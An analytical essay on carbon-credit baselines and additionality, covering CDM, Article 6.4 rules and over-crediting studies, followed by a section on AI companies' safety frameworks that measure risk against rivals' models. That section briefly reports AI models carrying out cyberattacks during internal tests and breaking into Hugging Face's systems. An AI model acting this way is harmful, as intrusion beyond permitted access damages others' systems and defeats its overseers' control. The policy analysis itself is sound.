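Developers and host countries have this problem in mind when they object that the cuts will deter good projects. Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) reports a demand at the June 2025 climate talks in Bonn for a solid justification of the 1% figure. Martin Hession, who then chaired the Supervisory Body, replied that it was "aligning with the Paris ambition". His reply explains why baselines should fall over time, but not why the minimum rate should be the same for a landfill and a steel mill. The standard does let methods set faster rates for some activities.

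Other critics think the rules are too weak. Romm and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the new UN rules had not solved the quality problem. The table supports them on non-additional projects, though the cuts deal with modest errors that the CDM would have left in place.

### The additionality tests

The 2024 standard keeps the CDM's main tests but gives developers less freedom to choose among them. The table lists the main rules on baselines and additionality, along with the problems they address.

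| Problem in the earlier schemes | New rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could choose the barrier test over the investment test | The investment test is the default, and anyone relying on barriers must explain why it isn't sufficient | Developers still supply the forecasts |
| JI developers did not have to show that credits had influenced their decision | Developers must show that they considered the credits necessary when they decided | A notice sent in time doesn't prove that the credits mattered |
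| Baselines could rise above current emissions | Baselines fall every year | Exceptions for poor households |
| Developers chose the most generous inputs | Methods must choose cautious data and allow for uncertainty | The proposer of a method selects the sources |
| Credits could support equipment that would go on polluting for decades | Projects must show that they don't lock in high emissions | The Body is still revising this test |

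The lock-in rule is the main reason for the second version of UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, which the expert panel published as a draft in 2026.

The standard also covers government support, an issue that caused trouble with Indian wind tariffs. Methods must include subsidies, taxes and regulations in business as usual, so a wind farm that is profitable because of a tariff should earn no credits. There is an exception for policies that refer to the crediting scheme, or formally use it, as a means of implementation. A law requiring landfills to capture methane would normally make them ineligible, but they can stay eligible if the law includes the crediting scheme as the way to pay for the work. This exception removes a reason not to pass such laws, but two countries with the same requirement can get different numbers of credits because they worded it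 differently.

Neither standard changes who hires the auditor. The Body has started to supervise auditors more closely, according to UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026). Auditors must declare that they meet a new accreditation standard, and any that submit false information or hide relevant facts could lose their accreditation. On-site assessments were due to begin after 10 October 2026.

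### One baseline for all, or one for each

The baseline standard encourages a single baseline for a whole class of projects, because developers who estimate their own can choose favourable figures. But in California's forests, single baselines let owners with more carbon than average earn credits for doing nothing. Which approach is better depends on how much developers can exaggerate their own baselines.

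The five plants from the first section illustrate the trade-off. Without credits, they would emit 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tonnes. Each can cheaply cut 10 tonnes and joins only if it earns credits.

| Baseline | Plants that join | Credits | Real cuts, tonnes | Excess credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant's true emissions | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 for every plant | 3 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Each plant's emissions, overstated by 20% | 5 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
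| The plant's choice of 100 or its overstated figure | 5 | 154 | 50 | 104 |
| 80 for every plant, the level of the best performer | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Individual baselines are best if developers report honestly. A common baseline produces 30 excess credits whatever developers claim, which is fewer than individual baselines produce once developers overstate their emissions by more than 6%, but it loses 20 tonnes of real cuts. The strict benchmark loses 40 tonnes, but it would work better for projects that can make deep cuts, such as replacing a coal boiler with a heat pump.

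The 2024 standard lets developers choose between the two kinds of baseline, the option that produces the most excess credits. A standardized baseline is optional unless the host country or the Supervisory Body makes it compulsory. Developers who would earn more credits under the standardized one can use it, and the others can apply a different approved approach.

The standard improves on California's rules in other ways. Countries should split a class when its members differ greatly in performance. A standardized baseline normally expires after three years, whereas California's forest rules went a decade without a scientific update. When a country updates a baseline, however, registered projects keep the earlier version until their crediting period ends, as they did in the CDM.

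### Renewable power as the test

Wind and solar costs have fallen so far that many plants are profitable without selling credits, so these plants show whether the new tests can keep out projects that don't need help. The Supervisory Body adopted a method for them in July 2026. UNFCCC's *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system* covers only new plants that sell all their power to the grid and limits hydropower plants to 15 megawatts. The investment test still applies.

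The panel's July briefing on the draft, UNFCCC's *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system* (2026), describes a sensitivity test in which developers vary their assumptions by 10% either way. In the earlier example, this test would catch an owner who reports an income of 13.3 instead of 14, because adding 10% gives about 14.6, which is above the 13.4 the plant needs. It would miss an owner who reports 12, because adding 10% gives only 13.2. If auditors applied it strictly, it would also reject an honest owner with a true income of 12.5, who needs the credits.

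The common practice test relies less on the developer. It measures a technology's share of the generating capacity added to a grid in the three latest years, and a technology above a set threshold fails. The panel offered the Body three levels, with higher limits for the least developed countries and small island states. This is how many countries would still be open to credits for projects starting in 2025:

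| Threshold (other countries / least developed and small island states) | Wind | Solar | Hydropower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% / 5% | 141 | 87 | 87 |
| 5% / 10% | 159 | 116 | 95 |
| 10% / 15% | 176 | 146 | 105 |

At the middle level, solar power would have qualified in 151 countries for projects starting in 2021, so the test responds as a technology spreads. But a national threshold can't distinguish between projects within a country. If wind power is still rare, a farm on the windiest site next to a substation passes along with a farm on a poor site. Calel and colleagues found that the CDM favoured the good sites in India, and this test wouldn't prevent that until wind power was common enough to lose eligibility nationwide.

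The panel recognized that a loose threshold lets in projects that would have been built anyway, while a strict one excludes projects held back by expensive loans, uncertain policy or weak grids. It considered admitting only projects in the least developed countries and small island states, but thought that how widely a technology is used was a better guide. The restriction would also have excluded 190 of the 206 renewable projects and programmes that were moving over from the CDM with their governments' approval, and 489 of the 517 proposed new ones. The adopted method has no such restriction. The Body asked the panel to review the thresholds as evidence comes in.

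The voluntary market has reached a similar position. In 2024 the Integrity Council refused to give its quality label to existing renewable-power methods because it judged their additionality tests too weak. By July 2026 it had approved VMR0017, a Verra method with different country limits for each technology. Gold Standard is stricter. It accepts projects only from poorer countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries, and it limits how widespread the technology can already be. In December 2025 its *Requirements for baseline determination in methodologies* also adopted the idea of a downward adjustment to baselines.

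The panel also found a flaw in the first-year cut, which the baseline standard fixes in tonnes even though a plant's first calendar year may be short. A wind farm that opens in October might have a baseline of 20,000 tonnes that year and 80,000 in each full year afterwards. Its initial cut would be 2,000 tonnes, only 2.5% of a full year's baseline. The new method uses a percentage instead, so the farm's baseline is cut by 10% every year, plus the annual increase. The Body wants the same change in the general standard. The July 2026 draft of the second version of the UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* extends the rules to programmes of many small projects and keeps the 10% and 1% figures.

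The 18 responses to the consultation on the renewable method included proposals from developers to recalculate the initial cut or drop it. The panel rejected these proposals because they conflicted with the scheme's rules. It could not tell governments how many credits their projects would lose because it had not estimated the number.

### The first credits

The other early methods cover waste gas and cooking. The first, for landfill gas, was due for adoption in October 2025, according to IETA (2025), a business association for carbon markets. Carbon Pulse's *PACM clean cooking methodology still needs work* (2026) reports that a method for nitrous oxide was ready for adoption by April 2026, but the one for clean cooking needed more work.

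The first credits came from a CDM project, so they did not have to wait for these methods. In February 2026 the Supervisory Body approved credits for the stove project in Myanmar that critics later said was over-credited. Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026) describes it as the first of 165 projects moving from the CDM. Governments had extended the deadline for these transfers to 30 June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *UN Body sets fast-track plan to deliver high-quality credits under Paris Agreement*.

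The CDM tested whether a project would go ahead without credits, but for many of these projects the question is now whether they would keep running without them. A wind farm that has been running for ten years will keep running as long as electricity sales cover its upkeep, so new credits won't add any wind power. A landfill that burns its methane might stop burning it if the credit income ended. Refusing credits to the wind farm would hurt an owner who borrowed against them, and might make investors doubt the next scheme. But if the wind farm does get credits, a buyer who uses them to emit more adds to total emissions.

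The Myanmar project received about 40% fewer credits than it would have under the CDM. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) attributes the reduction to updated values and more cautious calculations, which the Body had required for cookstove projects in 2025. Mkhuthazi Steleki, who chairs the Body, said the result ensures that each credit "genuinely represents a tonne reduced", but a 40% cut can't guarantee that. If the project would have been as over-credited under the CDM as the average project in Gill-Wiehl and colleagues' sample, it still received about 5.5 times too many credits. Whether it was over-credited that much depends on how many families use the stoves.

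South Korean companies can use some of these credits to meet their obligations under the country's emissions trading system, so a false credit would let them emit more without a real cut elsewhere. The European Union plans something similar on a larger scale. Its 2040 target is a 90% cut in emissions from 1990 levels, and from 2036 international credits may supply up to five percentage points of that cut. If the EU used the full allowance and half the credits were false, the real cut would be 87.5%.

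The Body's funding also depends on the flow of projects. Fewer CDM projects moved across than it had expected, which left it short of money in 2025, and in July 2026 it acknowledged a gap in its 2027 budget. Like the private registries, it would gain financially from approving more projects, although the cut in the Myanmar credits suggests that this hasn't yet made it lenient.

In July the Body sent the draft cooking method back to the panel with questions. One, about additionality, concerned the draft's threshold of 4.5% of households already having a working stove at least as efficient as the project's. The Body asked for the reasons behind the figure and whether the panel had allowed for the possibility that families would start buying better stoves at an accelerating rate.

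The Body approved two cookstove methods on 9 October 2026. In *New Rules, Old Questions*, Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026), students at the University of Southern California, object that credits still depend on assumptions about how much wood people would have cut and whether it would have grown back. Three days before the approval, more than 130 groups asked the Body to suspend the Myanmar credits and order an independent investigation, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026).

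## What the crediting cases share and where they differ

Two studies have tried to estimate how much of the whole market is sound, which a study of one project type can't show. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, written for the European Commission, concluded that 85% of the CDM projects they covered had a low likelihood of delivering real and correctly counted reductions, and 2% a high likelihood. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimated that fewer than 16% of 972 million credits from several schemes represented real reductions. The two figures measure different things, and both depend heavily on a few choices.

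### Rating whole classes of project

Cames and colleagues rated whole types of CDM project by reviewing their rules and documents, not by measuring emissions. A type could rate high only if its projects were likely to need the credits and unlikely to have inflated baselines. The ratings cover 76% of projects and 85% of the credits that projects could have earned from 2013 to 2020, many of which were never issued.

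| Project type | Projects | Potential credits, millions | Likely to need credits? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 2,362 | 1,397 | Doubtful | Low |
| Hydropower | 2,010 | 1,669 | Doubtful | Low |
| Waste heat and fuel switching | 373 | 454 | Doubtful | Low |
| Cookstoves, and lighting under the older methods | 81 | 6 | Doubtful in many places | Low |
| Biomass power | 342 | 162 | Varies | Medium |
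| Landfill gas | 284 | 163 | Yes | Medium |
| Coal mine methane | 83 | 170 | Yes | Medium |
| Adipic acid | 4 | 257 | Yes | Medium |
| HFC-23, older rules | 5 | 191 | Yes | Medium |
| HFC-23, 2011 rules | 14 | 184 | Yes | High |
| Nitric acid | 97 | 175 | Yes | High |

Wind and hydropower make up 77% of these projects, so the 85% largely reflects one judgement about power plants that sell to a grid. Cames and colleagues based it on how little credits added to a project's return. For a wind farm, credits added two or three percentage points, less than the difference that local tariffs, wind and interest rates could make. But they also cite a 2014 paper by Liu, which found that the CDM did more than twice as much to spread wind power in China as falling costs and industrial policy did.

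Later summaries often reduce the finding to additionality. INFRAS's *Clean Development Mechanism*, a web page from one of the institutes behind the study, states that about eight in ten projects would have gone ahead without the scheme. But the project types that Cames and colleagues considered likely to need the credits make up about 24% of the potential supply, and only 7% of the supply was rated high. Most of the difference comes from projects that needed the credits but had doubtful baselines.

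The scheme seems to have got worse even as its rules improved. In 2007 Schneider judged additionality unlikely or questionable for about 40% of registered projects, which were expected to earn 20% of the credits. His method was similar but not identical to the later study's. Projects whose only income was credits made up about two-thirds of the portfolio then, but less than a quarter of the potential supply in 2013–2020, because thousands of power projects had joined. The Board tightened many methods but never excluded a doubtful type of project.

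It also loosened some rules. Lighting programmes, which replaced old bulbs with efficient ones, counted as automatically additional if each unit was within a limit equivalent to about 46,000 bulbs, so any programme that handed out single bulbs qualified. Twelve Chinese programmes used this rule to register in December 2012, two months after China began banning the most wasteful bulbs. A stricter method followed in 2013, but developers could still choose the old one.

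### Pooling the measurements

Probst and colleagues screened tens of thousands of search results and kept 65 studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project. Only 14 of the 65 covered projects that had issued credits. For each of those, the researchers divided the estimated reductions by the credits issued, then averaged the results by project type.

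| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Evidence behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Two CDM plants and Russian JI sites |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Two Russian projects |
| Cookstoves | 11% | Two studies of 52 projects |
| Wind power in China | 0% | One thesis chapter on 1,494 CDM projects |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Two studies of 106 projects |

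HFC-23 projects are the best-known scandal in carbon crediting, but a far larger share of their credits is real than for wind power. This is because manipulation usually adds false credits to real ones. A factory that raises its waste ratio from 2% to 3% still destroys the original 2%, so two-thirds of its credits are real, whereas a wind farm that would have been built anyway earns no real credits.

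By these figures, 812 million of the 972 million credits probably represent no reduction. Probst and colleagues estimate that under 16% of the credits represent real reductions, although their own totals give 16.5%.

In the thesis chapter, Chan and Huenteler compared Chinese wind farms that had CDM support with farms that did not. They found no statistically significant evidence that the supported farms were less profitable, and Probst and colleagues counted this as 0% of the credits being real. But a result that isn't significant doesn't establish that no farm needed the money. The comparison group is also in doubt, since Calel and colleagues could not identify any Chinese wind farm without CDM support. Their own study of India did not enter the average because it gave only an upper limit, that up to 48% of the credits could be real.

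Going by the published totals, the two types scored at zero supplied about a quarter or more of the 972 million credits. If half of the credits from those two types were real, the overall share of real credits would rise to at least 28%.

The overall share depends on which projects were studied. The pool includes only credits that the studies covered, so it leaves out some of the 540 million HFC-23 credits. Adding those at 68% would raise the overall share to about a third. If Munnings and colleagues are right that over-crediting and under-crediting of HFC-23 roughly cancelled out, the share would be about 45%. Hydropower would lower it if those projects turned out to resemble wind, but no study of hydropower, landfill gas or waste heat recovery in factories met the criteria.

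Probst and colleagues call the 812 million a lower bound because other project types must have produced some false credits too. That is right for the number of false credits, but including those projects could raise or lower the percentage.

**Forests.** Probst and colleagues had estimates for 26 forest projects from both West's group and Guizar-Coutiño's. West's group estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and Guizar-Coutiño's estimated 18.5%, and the two sets of results were only moderately correlated. Across their full samples, the estimates were 8% and 42%. Later estimates of 13% from Tang and colleagues and 9% from Swinfield and colleagues suggest that 25% is too high.

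The figure leaves out three problems, and correcting for any of them would lower the share of credits that represent real emission reductions. Other research that Probst and colleagues cite found that developers overstated the carbon in each hectare of tropical forest by 23% to 30%. A review of 57 forest projects found that they had received 26.5% more credits than they would have with adequate insurance against fire and logging. The rating firm Calyx Global found that more than half of cookstove projects operate in areas where forest projects also earn credits, so two projects may be selling credits for the same trees.

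Several of the researchers were assessing their own studies. West handled the forest projects, Schneider the chemical plants, and Haya and Gill-Wiehl the cookstoves. Two people extracted the figures independently and the data are public, so others can check for bias. But Schneider, who sits on the CDM's Executive Board, also reviewed the Cames study, so the two big estimates are not independent of each other. Romm and colleagues draw on both to conclude that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more.

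An earlier draft, *Systematic review of the actual emissions reductions of carbon offset projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2023), put the share of credits that represented real emissions reductions at 12% overall and 0.4% for cookstoves. The cookstove estimate rose to 11% a year later.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, collected evidence from all sides. In *Evidence Synthesis Report Part 1*, Borjigin-Wang, Benson and Patrizio (2024) sorted 41 submissions on whether credits deliver what they promise by the strength of their evidence. The stronger evidence, mostly peer-reviewed or from governments, suggested that various types of credit did not deliver. The weaker evidence, including commentary, news coverage and private reports, was evenly split. The report warned against generalizing from these submissions to all credits.

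No single change above would bring the real share to half. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the ranking of project types is easier to trust because it matches what Cames and colleagues found by reading the rules. Projects that sell something besides credits do worst on additionality, and those that only destroy a waste gas do best.

### The cases side by side

Times in the table run roughly from the first credits, or from the rule in question, to the first systematic outside check.

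| Case | Who set the baseline | Who checked it | Main failure | What exposed it, and after how long | Did a fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23, CDM | Operators' past records, with caps | Paid auditor, UN Board | Manipulation | Operators' own monitoring reports, 5 years | Stricter rule, hardly used |
| Waste gas, Russia | Operators, under state rules | Paid auditor | Manipulation | Jump in plant records, 4 years | Scheme ended first |
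| Coal heaps, Ukraine | Developers | Paid auditor, government | Favourable inputs | Review of documents, 3 years after most approvals | Scheme ended first |
| Wind farms, India | Grid average, plus developers' profit forecasts | Paid auditor, Indian authority, UN Board | Selection | Unsupported farms nearby, 10 years | Partly: registries barred most new wind farms |
| Pig farms, China | Developers | Paid auditor | Favourable inputs | Official cost statistics, under 5 years | Not yet |
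| Tropical forests | Developers | Paid auditor | Favourable inputs, selection, forecast error | Satellite maps of similar forests, 10 years | Too early to tell |
| Forests, California | State regulator | State regulator, paid auditor | Selection | Forest Service plots, 8 years | Not yet |
| Cookstoves | Developers, with default values | Paid auditor | Favourable inputs, alleged fraud at one firm | Published field studies, over 10 years | Meters look promising |
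| Nitric acid, CDM | Operators' measurements, later a benchmark | Paid auditor, UN Board | Possible manipulation | UN panel's comparison with standard values, 6 years | Yes |

Most of these failures had more than one cause. Tropical forest baselines were too high partly because clearing in Brazil fell unexpectedly, but forecasting errors alone would also have made many baselines too low.

The 2011 fix for HFC-23 came too late to matter much. According to Probst and colleagues, most factories never applied the new rule, because demand for their credits had collapsed and they stopped issuing them. The ban on crediting new wind farms was incomplete. Romm and colleagues report that Verra and Gold Standard kept issuing credits to farms they had already registered, while a newer registry, the Global Carbon Council, accepted projects that Verra and Gold Standard would have turned away.

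### Conditions that the failures share

In each case, the party that would earn more from a generous baseline also knew the most about what would happen without the credits. This was true even in California, where the state set the baseline.

Developers also paid the auditors, and none of the failures in the table came to light through an audit. Almost every scheme used this arrangement, so it is hard to say how much better independent auditors would have done. JI's largest auditor approved far more implausible projects than the others did. That may mean it was more lenient, but developers could choose whom to hire, so it may also have attracted weaker projects. An independent auditor could have caught the pig farms' missing savings or the Russian plants' contradictory documents, but no auditor could have looked up what an Indian developer would have built without the CDM.

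Buyers had little reason to want strict counting either, since every credit counts as one tonne. Suppose two firms hand out identical stoves. One counts accurately and has 100 credits to sell. The other uses the average inputs that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found and has about 900, so it can earn the same at a ninth of the price. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 companies that used the most credits from three large registries between 2020 and 2023. It found that 87% of those companies' credits came from project types with a high risk of over-crediting.

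Finally, checking a baseline afterwards required data that the developer did not control, such as satellite images, government statistics or the example of a neighbour who had gone ahead without credits. HFC-23 is a partial exception, because the data came from the factories, but the CDM had made them publish it. For many types of project nobody has found a suitable comparison, so a buyer can't judge their quality from the lack of a damning study.

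### Where crediting held up better

The nitric acid projects had the same kinds of auditors, buyers and informed owners, so these conditions don't guarantee failure. As in JI, owners had no reason to destroy their nitrous oxide without credits. Under the CDM's first method for the most common technique, the operator set the baseline by measuring the plant's emissions in the months before installing the equipment. Running the plant badly during those months would have raised the baseline for years. One plant reported 37 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, while the average across the scheme's plants was 8.6.

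The Board's own technical panel noticed the high figures, and in 2013 the Board withdrew the method. When older plants renewed their crediting periods, the Board capped what they could claim and lowered the cap by 0.2 kilograms a year. Newer plants got a benchmark of 3.7 kilograms, falling to 2.5 by 2020, whatever they emitted. This removed the reward for running a plant badly, and an operator who found a cleaner process now earned more credits.

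| Plant's emissions without equipment, kg per tonne of acid | After a 70% cut | Real reduction | Credited at the 3.7 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.05 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| 8.6 | 2.58 | 6.02 | 1.12 |
| 37 | 11.1 | 25.9 | 0 |

The cleanest plant gets 8% too many credits, while the average one gets less than a fifth of what it has earned. A benchmark this strict would drive out most projects of other kinds. The average plant here could afford it because the equipment cost about €0.90 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent cut, or about €4.80 for each credit the plant received. The cost per credit was well below the price of credits in 2010 but far above the price in 2012. The dirtiest plant could have cut emissions the most but would have had no reason to join.

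Landfill gas projects also had an easy case for additionality. Collecting and flaring methane earns nothing without credits, and even projects that sold energy returned an average of under 3% without credits and about 17% with them. That difference was so large that moderate errors in the forecast hardly mattered, whereas at a wind farm an auditor had to detect a change of two or three percentage points in a forecast that could easily be wrong by more.

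The landfill baselines were weaker. Where the law required some gas capture but did not specify how much, the method assumed that without the project the operator would have captured a fifth as much. If a project captures 1,000 tonnes of methane and the law alone would have led the operator to capture 500, the operator gets credit for 800 tonnes but has cut emissions by only 500. Operators could also create more methane to capture. Cames and colleagues describe engineers at one Chinese landfill who proudly explained that they had done this by stacking the waste higher. Governments also had a reason not to enforce capture laws, because projects could earn credits where such a law existed but nobody enforced it.

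Credits are the only income for landfill and HFC-23 projects, so their owners can easily show that they need the credits, but they also gain most from inflating the baseline. When credits are a small extra, as at a wind farm, the owner gains less from inflating the baseline, but many applicants would have built anyway.

Adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, shows that over-crediting can happen even without an inflated baseline. Four CDM plants earned credits for destroying the nitrous oxide they produced, and their baseline per tonne of acid was slightly low. But the credits were worth so much that when demand slumped in 2008 and 2009, these plants appear to have taken business from competitors, some of which were already destroying theirs. Cames and colleagues cite estimates that this shift produced 17% too many credits in 2008 and 21% in 2009. They recommended one strict benchmark for every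 plant in the world.

Metered cookstove projects avoided the problem differently, by measuring use instead of asking people about it. Romm and colleagues list some clean cookstove projects, landfill gas, and certain technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air among the few project types whose main problems good design could solve.

Malte Toetzke, a co-author of the pooled study, argues in a press release from his university, TUM (2024), that credits should go only to projects that are difficult to finance any other way, and that the resulting higher prices would push companies to cut their own emissions. The market would be small, since by Cames and colleagues' ratings this rule would have excluded about three-quarters of the CDM's potential supply.

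Some of what remained did not need a market either. Destroying industrial waste gases costs so little that governments can require it or pay for it directly. Cames and colleagues recommended closing the CDM to HFC-23 projects even though the 2011 rule had largely fixed their baselines.

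## AI safety frameworks that count only added risk

In a safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, how much ability calls for stronger protection, and who decides whether to release a model. Thirteen organizations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now expect similar documents from large developers.

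OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" for weapons if it could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It can't release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting access. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. A model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

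Absolute risk is the total chance of harm. Marginal risk is the part that a model adds to a baseline, and that baseline has to be estimated, as it does for a carbon credit. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk. Nobody can observe the yearly chance of a biological attack, but a company can give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one use the model, and compare the results.

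### Four possible baselines

Suppose the yearly chance of a large biological attack would be 1.0% without AI, is 1.7% with the models now on the market, and would be 1.8% if a company released a new model. In this invented example, the added risk is 0.1 percentage points when measured against the current market and 0.8 points when measured against a world without AI.

| Baseline | Chance under the baseline | Rise with the new model |
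|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.1% | 0.7 points |
| The market when the company released its last model | 1.5% | 0.3 points |
| The market now, including a rival's similar model | 1.7% | 0.1 points |

The first two figures include risk that other companies' models have already created. The last leaves out everything that has already happened, including the effect of the company's own earlier models.

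OpenAI's weapons threshold comes close to the first baseline, since it measures how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the second for its most serious weapons threshold. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have to recruit such a specialist.

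The third baseline is convenient because a company can test both models itself, since both are its own. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison between an upgraded Claude model and the previous version. The fourth baseline has caused most of the argument, because a company's rivals can change it.

A baseline for the speed of AI research is harder to choose. OpenAI uses a fixed year, 2024, and counts a model as Critical if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took that year, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, the equivalent of two normal years of progress in one.

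In July 2026 Anthropic decided how its threshold would treat a case where AI speeds up research while progress from other sources slows. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, would now run at 4 without AI tools, and still runs at 10 with them. AI has made research two and a half times as fast, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress must be twice as fast as both the best sustained rate on record and the rate expected without AI. Its reason is that a steady trend may well stay steady. Using the recorded past rate also makes the threshold easier to check, since the rate without AI tools is a guess. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

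### What the policies allow

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, its framework lets it adjust its own safeguards for that kind of ability. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, with evidence to support that.

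Rivals' models can also affect a decision when this clause isn't invoked. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose, based on public evidence. The three conditions don't apply to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It has no clause on adjusting to rivals. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" until it has added enough safeguards, but the document gives no figure for what is acceptable. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

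The clause on rivals may change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, for cyberattacks.

Williams and colleagues found comparisons with other companies' models, or wording that would allow them, in the 2025 frameworks of four more developers.

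| Framework | What the model is compared with | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information now available, including models anyone can download | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a weapons or cyberattack threshold |
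| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How strongly to guard the model's weights |

Meta's test was the most permissive. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not occur without it. If two companies release equally capable models, an attacker can use either one, so under a literal reading of the test neither model meets the threshold, however dangerous both are. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

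### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

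Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The old policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

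Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could cite marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it can instead cite marginal risk to help justify going ahead at all when the risk from the whole industry is high. If it does, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

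Anthropic also has to report absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes an estimate of the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and it must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

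A comparison with rivals might have left that rating unchanged, because Anthropic's incidents would have looked ordinary beside OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing that summer.

The new policy is weaker in how it treats missing evidence. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model able to automate AI research. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them are containing the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Without that evidence, neither promise binds, although the company would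 "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Under OpenAI's clause, a lack of evidence about rivals leaves the safeguards unchanged.

### What the European code permits

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the EU's AI law. The Code distinguishes security, which means protecting a model's weights from theft, from safety, which means preventing harm from the model itself. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped lead the drafting of the Code, think it appears to let companies judge security risks against models that anyone can download. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks.

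Counting only added risk is easiest to defend when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. If people can already download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains little by stealing another, and expensive security adds little protection. The argument fails if the guarded model is better than the free one, but the company can test both, since it has its own model and can download the other.

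Another of the Code's rules, which OpenAI's governance framework cites, exempts developers from updating their reports on models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

### Why a developer might compare itself with rivals

Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also blocks some questions from medical researchers. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, these safeguards burden the company without reducing the help available to the attacker.

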